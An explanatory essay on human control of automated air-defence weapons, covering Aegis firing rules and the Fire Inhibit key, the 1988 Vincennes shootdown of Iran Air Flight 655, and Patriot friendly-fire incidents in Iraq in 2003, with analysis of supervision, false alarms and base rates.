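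The crew can physically prevent the weapons from firing with the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. While the key is out, or in the position that shows a red light, the weapons get no electrical signal to fire, whatever command the computer sends. When an officer turns the key, the light goes green and the weapons can fire. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer turned the key to green only after the target had appeared, and back to red as soon as the missiles had left. The crew then repeated the shot and destroyed their own missile in flight by pressing a button.

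An officer who turns the key for one visible target is in effect approving that shot, so using Auto-Special this way is close to having a human in the loop. If the officer leaves the key on green during a raid, the ship can fire on every track that meets the rules, including any that nobody has looked at. If the key is left on red, the ship cannot fire its missiles until somebody turns it, however good the rules are, much as the Stark could not use its gun while the gun was on standby.

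The crew can still press the abort button after launch, but they have little time. If Aegis fired at the friendly jet under the invented rule from 30 kilometres away, and its missile averaged 1,000 metres per second, the missile and the jet would meet after about 24 seconds. Somebody would have to realise the mistake and press the button within that time.

Montgomery describes the human step before firing as the Navy's normal practice. Aegis operators told her in interviews that the decision to use lethal force belonged to a person, specifically the captain.

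### From the single shot to the rule

With Auto-Special active, the captain decides in advance what kind of target to fire at, possibly months before any object fits the description. The computer then checks particular objects against that description. Galluch said the aim was always that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". That is accurate if activating the rule counts as the decision, but the captain may never have seen the object the missile hits.

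When firing rules are set in advance, the board can discuss them for weeks with maps and intelligence reports, and the crew can test and change them. An officer in the middle of a raid has only seconds to decide and may be tired or frightened. Setting the rules in advance also makes it clear who is responsible. Scharre contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot system in 2003, whose designers had written the rules years earlier and whose operators could only choose among a few modes. In his view, Aegis automation reflects what the captain wants, while Patriot's reflected what its designers and testers wanted.

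When the computer fires by a preset rule, the captain loses the chance to use information the rule leaves out. For example, a person looking at a track might know that the carrier has just reported a damaged aircraft on its way home. The computer can take that into account only if somebody changes the track's label or the rule in time.

Calabrese went further than Galluch in his 2021 interview. He said Aegis had in theory been able to operate fully autonomously from the start, and that how far crews used this ability depended on how much they trusted it. He said events now moved so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", which left operators with command by negation.

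Calabrese spoke for the company that sells the automation, and his claim is too broad. It fits the fast missiles of the hypothetical raid, but not an aircraft at high altitude. He also said that newer software shows operators the reasons or probabilities behind the computer's choices. This information could help a supervisor veto a bad choice, but only if there is time to read it.

Montgomery, who had no product to sell, also thinks the Navy relies too much on human approval. Her paper opens with an invented attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, as is usual in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can respond. The scenario resembles what happened to the Stark.

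### How far to trust the rules

Supporters of the Aegis approach can point to a good safety record. Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no accident like the Vincennes shootdown in nearly thirty years, although Aegis ships were constantly deployed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of Patriot's mistakes, told him that Aegis crews improve because they use the system every day at sea and see the results. Hawley also said the Navy had spent heavily on training and that its senior officers were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes.

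The thirty-year record is weaker evidence for automatic firing than it looks. Galluch said that crews do not sail with weapons rules active unless they expect a fight, so Aegis spent most of that time with the automation off. Aegis ships also saw little combat against missiles in that period. In December 2024, during heavier fighting, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18.

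The main argument against relying on rules is that the crew cannot foresee every situation. Scharre points out that a test with the weapons disabled shows only how the rules work in peacetime traffic. In war, airliners may change their routes, damaged aircraft may return low and without working radios, and the enemy may imitate something harmless. An enemy who learns a rule's limits can also attack in a way the rule does not cover. The invented rule would not cover a drone flying at 50 metres per second. If the crew lowered the minimum speed to include the drone, the rule could also cover helicopters and light aircraft.

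Rules can also combine in ways that nobody intended. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might overlap, and the crew has to check that a rule protecting an airliner does not conflict with one that targets it. Galluch said that crews test for such overlaps, but Montgomery found that operators distrusted the automatic mode partly because they did not fully understand how the rules interacted. The only interviewee she names on this point is a former air-defence instructor at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

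The radar was their other reason for distrust. Rough weather and nearby coastlines can create false tracks or hide real objects. Even a perfectly written rule fails if the track is wrong. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that counts Aegis among existing weapons with autonomous functions, claims that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. This is only partly true of Aegis, because the crew can write new rules at sea, which gives them more control than the owners of most automated systems have. But they cannot easily change the quality of the radar data, the list of conditions a rule can use, or how the screens present a doubtful track.

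Much of the safety also comes from the crew staying on board. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejected the idea that Aegis is a precedent for weapons that hunt for targets without supervision. He said the comparison would hold only if a crew set a ship to Auto-Special, pointed it at enemy territory and got off.

### Testing Aegis against raids

The Navy's requirement for self-defence is a "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that a ship stops every missile in a raid. If a ship has a 95 percent chance of stopping each missile and the outcomes are independent, it stops all ten missiles in a raid only 60 percent of the time. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because the ship must use the same illuminators, computers and crew against all the missiles.

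The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, could not check the requirement. Its *Aegis Modernization* assessment for the 2014 fiscal year explains that the Navy had no adequate computer model of the whole combat system and no Aegis-equipped test ship on which to try the complete self-defence sequence. During one test that year, a target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville, and the repairs delayed the next stage of testing. Because of the risk of such accidents, the Navy limits what it fires at ships with people on board.

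The problem remained four years later. DOT&E's *Aegis*, for the 2018 fiscal year, reports that recent versions performed about as well as earlier ones against single missiles, whether subsonic or supersonic and diving from high altitude. Tests against several targets went less well, mainly because of problems in running them. In one, the cruiser USS Mobile Bay intercepted every target, but the targets had flown a very different pattern from the planned one, so the test did not meet its objectives. Another was meant to combine small boats, a raid of subsonic missiles and a drone, but problems with the range and the ship's schedule reduced it to the drone alone.

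Live tests could not settle the question even if they all went to plan. To show with 95 percent confidence that a ship stops the whole raid at least nine times in ten, the Navy would need 29 test raids in a row in which no missile got through. Each would use several drones and defensive missiles. The Navy therefore needs a computer model, and live tests to check that the model is right. In 2018 DOT&E was still asking for a model good enough to assess the newest destroyers, and the Navy planned to have one ready in 2023.

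DOT&E also found weaknesses in the testing of computer security. Tests of one version in 2014 revealed significant problems, whose details are classified. The Navy later cancelled security tests for another version, and a hurricane postponed them for a third. Computer security matters more for Aegis than for a gun with a few fixed settings, because an intruder who could alter tracks or rules might change what the ship fires at.

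### Newer software

The Navy has replaced much of the software since Aegis entered service. Ships once had to switch between separate programs for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, but Baseline 9 of the software can do both at once. Baseline 10 adds software for a more sensitive radar, the SPY-6, which can detect targets earlier, giving the crew more time. Calabrese said in 2021 that new versions for destroyers, frigates and Coast Guard cutters came from one shared library of code, with functions switched on or off for each ship. Sharing code makes improvements easier to spread, but a fault in it could affect many ships.

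In June 2025, Watermolen described how the Navy tests new versions of Aegis, first in desktop simulations, then at sites on land and finally at sea. Nicholas Fronzo, the head of the Aegis programme at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, told her that the Navy informs crews of known defects so they can work around them. The Navy is also working to merge Aegis with the Ship Self-Defense System, which other warships use. Watermolen cites a 2025 test called Stellar Banshee as proof that Aegis can counter hypersonic missiles, but the ship in that test only simulated its shot.

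The change most relevant to automatic firing is the use of machine learning in radar processing. It now helps separate real targets from background noise, which is especially useful against small, cheap drones. This filtering happens before the computer compares a track with the crew's rules. A sailor can read a doctrine statement and see why it applied to a track, but finding out why a learned filter kept one faint echo and discarded another is harder. If the filter discards a real drone's echo, the computer has no track to check against the rules, and the system will not fire, even in Auto-Special.

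## USS Vincennes, 1988: a human decision against correct radar data

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly since take-off, but the crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

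The most detailed account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded each track and the buttons that most operators pressed, but not what the captain and his closest advisers were looking at on their own consoles. The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) held a separate inquiry.

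### The boats and the airliner

At about 07:00 Iranian time, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At 09:45 the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. The Vincennes sped towards the boats, and at 10:09 Captain Will Rogers asked for permission to fire. His superiors told him to check that the boats were not leaving. He replied that they were coming closer, and both American ships opened fire at 10:13.

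Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. It climbed along its assigned airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide. The Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the airway's centreline, so any flight to Dubai would come almost straight at it.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Height in Aegis (feet) | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
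| 10:17 | 47 | – | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule but misses the flight. |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends the first warning, on a military frequency. |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The crew also sends a warning on the civilian distress frequency. The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14. |
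| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task-force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but wants it warned first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge. |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire because nobody has detected a fighter's radar. |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | As the aircraft comes inside 15 miles, a sailor starts reporting that it is descending. |
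| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Rogers orders the attack and turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship. |

The fight with the boats continued throughout. At 10:20 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell in the combat information centre.

The airliner never answered the warnings. Seven of the 11 were on military frequencies that it could not receive. Most of those on the civilian frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course, position and ground speed. The ground speed was about 350 knots, but the pilots' instruments would have shown about 300. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, the ICAO inquiry found that only one warning was coded for the flight. The frigate USS Sides, about 18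 miles from the Vincennes, sent a warning with the airliner's transponder code only about 50 seconds before the launch.

Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. ICAO thought the pilots had probably heard some calls but assumed they were meant for another aircraft. Either would explain why the pilots did not reply. ICAO (1989) also found that they were properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly.

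### People fired the missiles

The crew identified the airliner as a fighter and decided to shoot it down, although some accounts say that Aegis made the identification or fired automatically. An operator labelled the track an assumed enemy, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor attached "F-14" to the symbol on the large screen. The anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order to engage. The missile supervisor asked him to confirm it and then pressed a button marked "Firing Authorize", and Rogers turned the key.

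Aegis could not distinguish between types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the report that nobody had claimed it could. The ship's only working Phalanx was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

After the shootdown the ship sent its superiors a description of the target that differs from the tapes in almost every detail.

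| | Aegis tapes, around launch | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

Only military aircraft use IFF Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The ship's intelligence linked Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor briefly saw that code on a separate device that read IFF replies only from a chosen distance. When an operator selected a moving track, the device did not follow it. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had moved several miles towards the ship, but the device was still set to read replies from near the airport.

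Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The airport was more than 40 miles away, but a layer of air near the sea's surface was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Aegis's IFF record for the airliner contained only Mode III replies.

Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. Such changes can happen when ships share radar data, because two ships may give the same aircraft different numbers and the system then drops one. A few minutes later, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles from the Vincennes. One popular explanation is that somebody asked about 4474 and got that aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

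Some evidence supports this. At 10:22 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, very close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. According to another operator, he announced at about the same time that "the contact" was descending, without giving a track number. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number.

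However, the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800, and Aegis dropped its track about 40 seconds later. Rogers heard the last reports of a descent after that, just before firing. The track number could have caused some early confusion, but nobody could have read those reports from the other aircraft's live track.

The four large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers showed each track's position, course and speed, but not its height. Each console also had a small text display that listed height as one of about ten items. It did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

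Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator, the sailor who kept reporting a descent, had mixed up height and distance, or that listeners had heard his distances as heights. If somebody heard 11, 10 and 9 miles as 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet, the aircraft would seem to be losing 1,000 feet per mile, which matches the rate of descent the coordinator apparently reported.

The figure of 7,800 feet may have come from even later, because Aegis recorded that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Fogarty used this reading to explain what one supervisor remembered. If he was right, the crew formed part of their impression of a diving fighter after they had fired.

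The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. An Iranian patrol plane to the west looked as though it could be guiding an attacker. The crew also knew about the attack on the Stark a year earlier, and the Navy's new rules stressed that a captain did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first.

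Two Navy medical specialists who examined the testimony thought "scenario fulfillment" might explain why the coordinator reported the opposite of what his display showed. This is when a person who is sure what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. He feared that the boats were distracting his commanders, so he repeated the warning whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

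Rogers's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the height on his own console. He told investigators he "had no reason to doubt them". He was also responsible for radio reports about the boats and the aircraft, which left him less time to check. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who might have caught the mistake, was new to the job.

### Would correct information have stopped the launch?

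Crowe thought the errors had probably not changed the outcome. In his view, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label, and a report that it was climbing would probably not have been decisive. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

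Fogarty and Crist have the better case. Most of the signs Rogers listed fit an ordinary flight to Dubai. The aircraft had left a shared airport, it was heading for the ship because the ship was under the airway, and airliners often do not answer military warnings. He also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was 3 or 4 miles from the centreline, although it was well inside the corridor. The large screen showed the corridor only as a single line.

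The military code and the descent would have pointed more clearly to an attack, but both were wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten unidentified aircraft approaching during such a fight is an attacker, and that a ship is 20 times as likely to read the military code from an attacker as from an airliner. Reading the code then raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 69 percent. If attackers are also ten times as likely to descend, a real descent raises it to 96 percent.

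The correct data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The code proves little, because fighters can send one too. But if airliners are ten times as likely as attackers to climb, the climb lowers the chance of an attack from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

The 96 percent figure also depends on the two reports being independent. The coordinator already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when he reported the descent. If that belief would have led him to report a descent whatever his display showed, his report added no information, and the chance should have stayed at 69 percent. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

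The Vincennes had humans in the loop at every stage, but this did not protect the airliner. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats. A person in the loop is no safeguard if they have only minutes to decide and are working from false information. The task-force commander's approval did not help either, because he had no usable live data link and had to rely on what the Vincennes's crew told him.

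The crew of the Sides had their own radar picture, and two of them concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, although the officer directing the ship's weapons did not remember hearing this. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. The Sides did not have Aegis, so a correct judgement did not require the most advanced equipment.

Montgomery, the US Navy commander who thinks the Navy relies too much on human approval, argues that policymakers have assumed human judgement to be better than machine performance. The Vincennes case supports her to the extent that people misreported correct radar measurements. But an automatic mode would have been safer only with the right rule. An altitude limit like the one in the earlier example would have spared the airliner, while a rule to fire at any approaching aircraft labelled as an assumed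 enemy could still have shot it down.

### The Navy, its critics and Iran

On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Defence officials at first said the ship had shot down an F-14, but corrected this within hours. For a time, the Navy continued to say that the airliner had been descending and using a military code.

By August the Pentagon had accepted that both claims were wrong but still defended the captain. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He recommended no punishment. At a news conference covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that Rogers never received clear evidence that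 the aircraft was not part of the attack. Crist had sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service in command of the ship.

Other critics blame the equipment. Even Crowe, who said Aegis had worked as designed, wanted its displays changed so that a captain could find vital information without looking back and forth between screens. But the displays don't fully explain the error, because the correct height was on a console directly in front of the adviser.

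Rogers's critics think he was too aggressive and created much of the time pressure himself by pursuing the boats. During the pursuit the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, as Crowe acknowledged on television in 1992. The crew had told the airliner in their warnings that the ship was in international waters. Rogers's defenders can reply that the boats had fired at his helicopter and were closing on his ships.

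Rogers could perhaps have waited a little longer. According to Navy intelligence, an F-14 would have to come within 2 miles to drop ordinary bombs, and the airliner would have taken about 75 seconds to fly from 10 miles away to 2. But he also had to consider guided missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and waiting would have left him less time for a second shot.

Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), its written argument to the International Court of Justice, called the shootdown "an international crime" and rejected the American claim that the crew had misidentified the aircraft. The crew had a schedule showing that Flight 655 was due over the Gulf between 09:50 and 10:45. No other airliner was due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning, and Flight 655 had not yet passed. Iran also objected that ICAO had relied heavily on an American report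 with hundreds of deletions, much of which ICAO's investigators could not check.

The argument about the schedule is strong, because the crew had enough information to realise that the aircraft was probably Flight 655. The identification supervisor seems to have missed it in the dark control room, partly because of the late departure and confusion over time zones. The claim that the Americans knew they were firing at an airliner is much weaker. Four minutes before firing, the Vincennes crew radioed that the aircraft was an F-14, when there was not yet a mistake to cover up. Iran was right that the United States controlled most of the evidence. But the tapes contradict the Navy's first account and support Iran's description of the flight, so the Navy is unlikely to have altered them to protect the crew.

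Iran also asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the attack and recognise it as an international crime. The council's March 1989 resolution, included in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), deplored the "accidental destruction" of the airliner and attributed it to "errors in identification". An Iranian delegate had warned at an earlier council meeting that such rulings would encourage more attacks, the Los Angeles Times reported. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

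### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended several changes that could have prevented particular mistakes:

- The large screens should be able to show height.
- The IFF device should be able to follow a selected track automatically.
- Live missile exercises should include drones that fly like airliners and use civilian codes, close to simulated attackers.
- The Navy should study how stress affects people on ships with systems as complex as Aegis.

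Crist added that battle simulations should measure how stress and overload affect participants. The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) took up this research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on it, trace its origins to both the Vincennes and the Stark.

The display that Morrison and colleagues tested drew on two theories of how experts make decisions. One is that they recognise a familiar pattern and act on it, and the other is that they build an explanation that accounts for the evidence. Both methods can be quick and effective, but both may also have misled the crew of the Vincennes, who saw a familiar pattern of attack and then fitted new reports into it.

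This is a good reason to show officers the evidence against a threat as well as the evidence for it, as the new display did. The display's track history would also have shown Flight 655 climbing steadily, so nobody would have had to remember its earlier altitudes. Teams did better with the display, but they were tested in simulated peacekeeping missions, not in a gun battle like the Vincennes's.

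The researchers also worked on training. McCarthy and colleagues described a computer course that sailors could follow at their own pace aboard ship. It taught facts and procedures for tactical decisions, and suited a Navy with less money, smaller crews and more time overseas. After seven years of separate work on displays and training, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to study the two together. This made sense because a better display aboard the Vincennes could have shown the climb more clearly, but the adviser still had to know to check it before repeating what he had heard.

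The research gives less support to the idea that stress alone caused the errors. In one experiment, training significantly affected team performance, but the researchers found no conclusive effect from the level of stress. A laboratory cannot recreate the fear of a real attack, so stress may still have mattered a great deal on the Vincennes. But the crew had other problems that would have caused trouble even on a calm day, including an IFF device that did not follow the target, large screens that did not show altitude, and an overloaded voice circuit.

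## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: operators who were supposed to supervise

The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct data from their computer, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the error began in the computers of the US Army's Patriot missile system. Twice they reported an enemy missile where there was only a friendly aircraft, and the soldiers supervising them did not catch the mistake. Patriot missiles killed two British airmen and an American pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

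### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where the operators sit, and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates a group of batteries. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, based mainly on how the object flies and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so it threatens the battery's crew directly.

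In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop" and must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator is "on the loop", supervising a system that can fire by itself. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the contractor's engineers where the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and the radar picture is more ambiguous. Its automatic mode also gave the crew few points at which to influence an engagement, and had no equivalent of the rules that an Aegis crew can write.

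Hawley, an engineering psychologist, took part in studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984. The studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle unusual cases, and the Army initially told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because engagements with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for an operator to control step by step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

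### 23 March: the Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time it was just below 18,000 feet and had begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming straight at them. The battery queried the target by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

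A British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out. Five of them concerned Patriot:

- **Classification.** The Army had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
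- **Rules of engagement.** These allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything the system classed as an anti-radiation missile.
- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms.
- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them.
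- **IFF procedures.** All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

The battery also had working equipment to query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4. The fault was in the Tornado, whose transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission. If the power failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have helped, but the board still counted their absence as a factor.

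US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British board also accepted that the crew had kept to the rules, but it thought the rules were bad. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) mentioned reports that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft, but the board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, which did not allow for where the Patriot batteries were.

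The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

### 24 March: the F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The other Patriot crew had thought the same type of missile was coming at them a day earlier.

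Government Executive reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, no human was on the loop. Public accounts do not give the state of the jet's IFF or how many seconds the pilot had. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire. The pilot also mistook the missile battery he was shooting at for an enemy one.

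Several other allied aircrews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the radar aircraft for help before a Patriot released its lock, according to the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

### 2 April: the F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted every target checked again before the system fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until someone returned the launcher to ready, which in theory put a human back in the loop.

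On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same threat.

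The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the track already met the conditions for firing, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two launches. White's father said the missiles reached his son in less than ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

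Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said that both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says the track was false, created by electromagnetic interference. In his account, the Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the jet instead. If he is right, IFF could hardly have helped, since a false track has no transponder to query.

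Hawley's version seems more likely, though he published it 13 years after the event. Unlike Central Command's summary, it explains how the system could report a fast missile when the only aircraft nearby were much slower jets. According to the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and broke the procedures for doing so, which fits Hawley's description of the order. If there was interference, it may have affected both radars, which would make the second battery's report weaker evidence than it seemed.

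Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missiles in flight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would face disciplinary action.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the weapons it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Enough other sensors recorded eight of these engagements for the panel to call them successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

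Claims about Patriot need some caution. NBC News reports that in 1991 the military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80 percent against Scuds, but congressional auditors later put the number of interceptions at no more than four out of 47. The 2003 figures are more convincing because they rest on several independent sensors, although the Iraqi missiles that year were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight.

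Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft along with the nine missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The first rate is much higher because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft.

In an invented example, a system correctly classes 99 percent of enemy missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 1,000. In one month, the enemy fires ten missiles and friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights. The system raises about ten correct alarms and 40 false ones, so any single alarm has only a 20 percent chance of being right.

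| Invented situation | Missiles classed as missiles | Friendly aircraft classed as missiles | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month: 10 missiles, 40,000 flights | 9.9 | 40 | 20% |
| The same month, with IFF clearing 95 percent of the false alarms | 9.9 | 2 | 83% |
| One large raid: 10 missiles, 40 friendly aircraft nearby | 9.9 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The system is equally accurate in the first and last rows, but an operator should trust it in only one of them. The Defense Science Board made the same criticism of Patriot's use in 2003. Its automatic procedures, and the training that taught operators to trust the software, were suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles at about 4,000 to one.

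The second row shows how much depends on IFF. The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever been determined enough to fix it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive, one cause in earlier tests was that so many radars queried the aircraft that their transponders overloaded.

A good supervisor would also help in the first situation. Suppose an operator can spot nine out of ten false alarms but also wrongly rejects one real missile in ten. Over the month, the operator saves 36 aircraft and lets one extra missile through. In the large raid, the same operator lets one extra missile through but saves only 0.036 of an aircraft on average. Human supervision is therefore most useful when attacks are rare, which is also when people find it hardest to stay alert.

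### Why people monitor badly

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked in an email how crews could be vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The email reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory and led to his study of what had gone wrong.

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee it, and had failed to see that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. A supervisor has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and keep track of everything in the air well enough to know when the machine is wrong. Hawley considers people very poor at both, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automatic system reliably.

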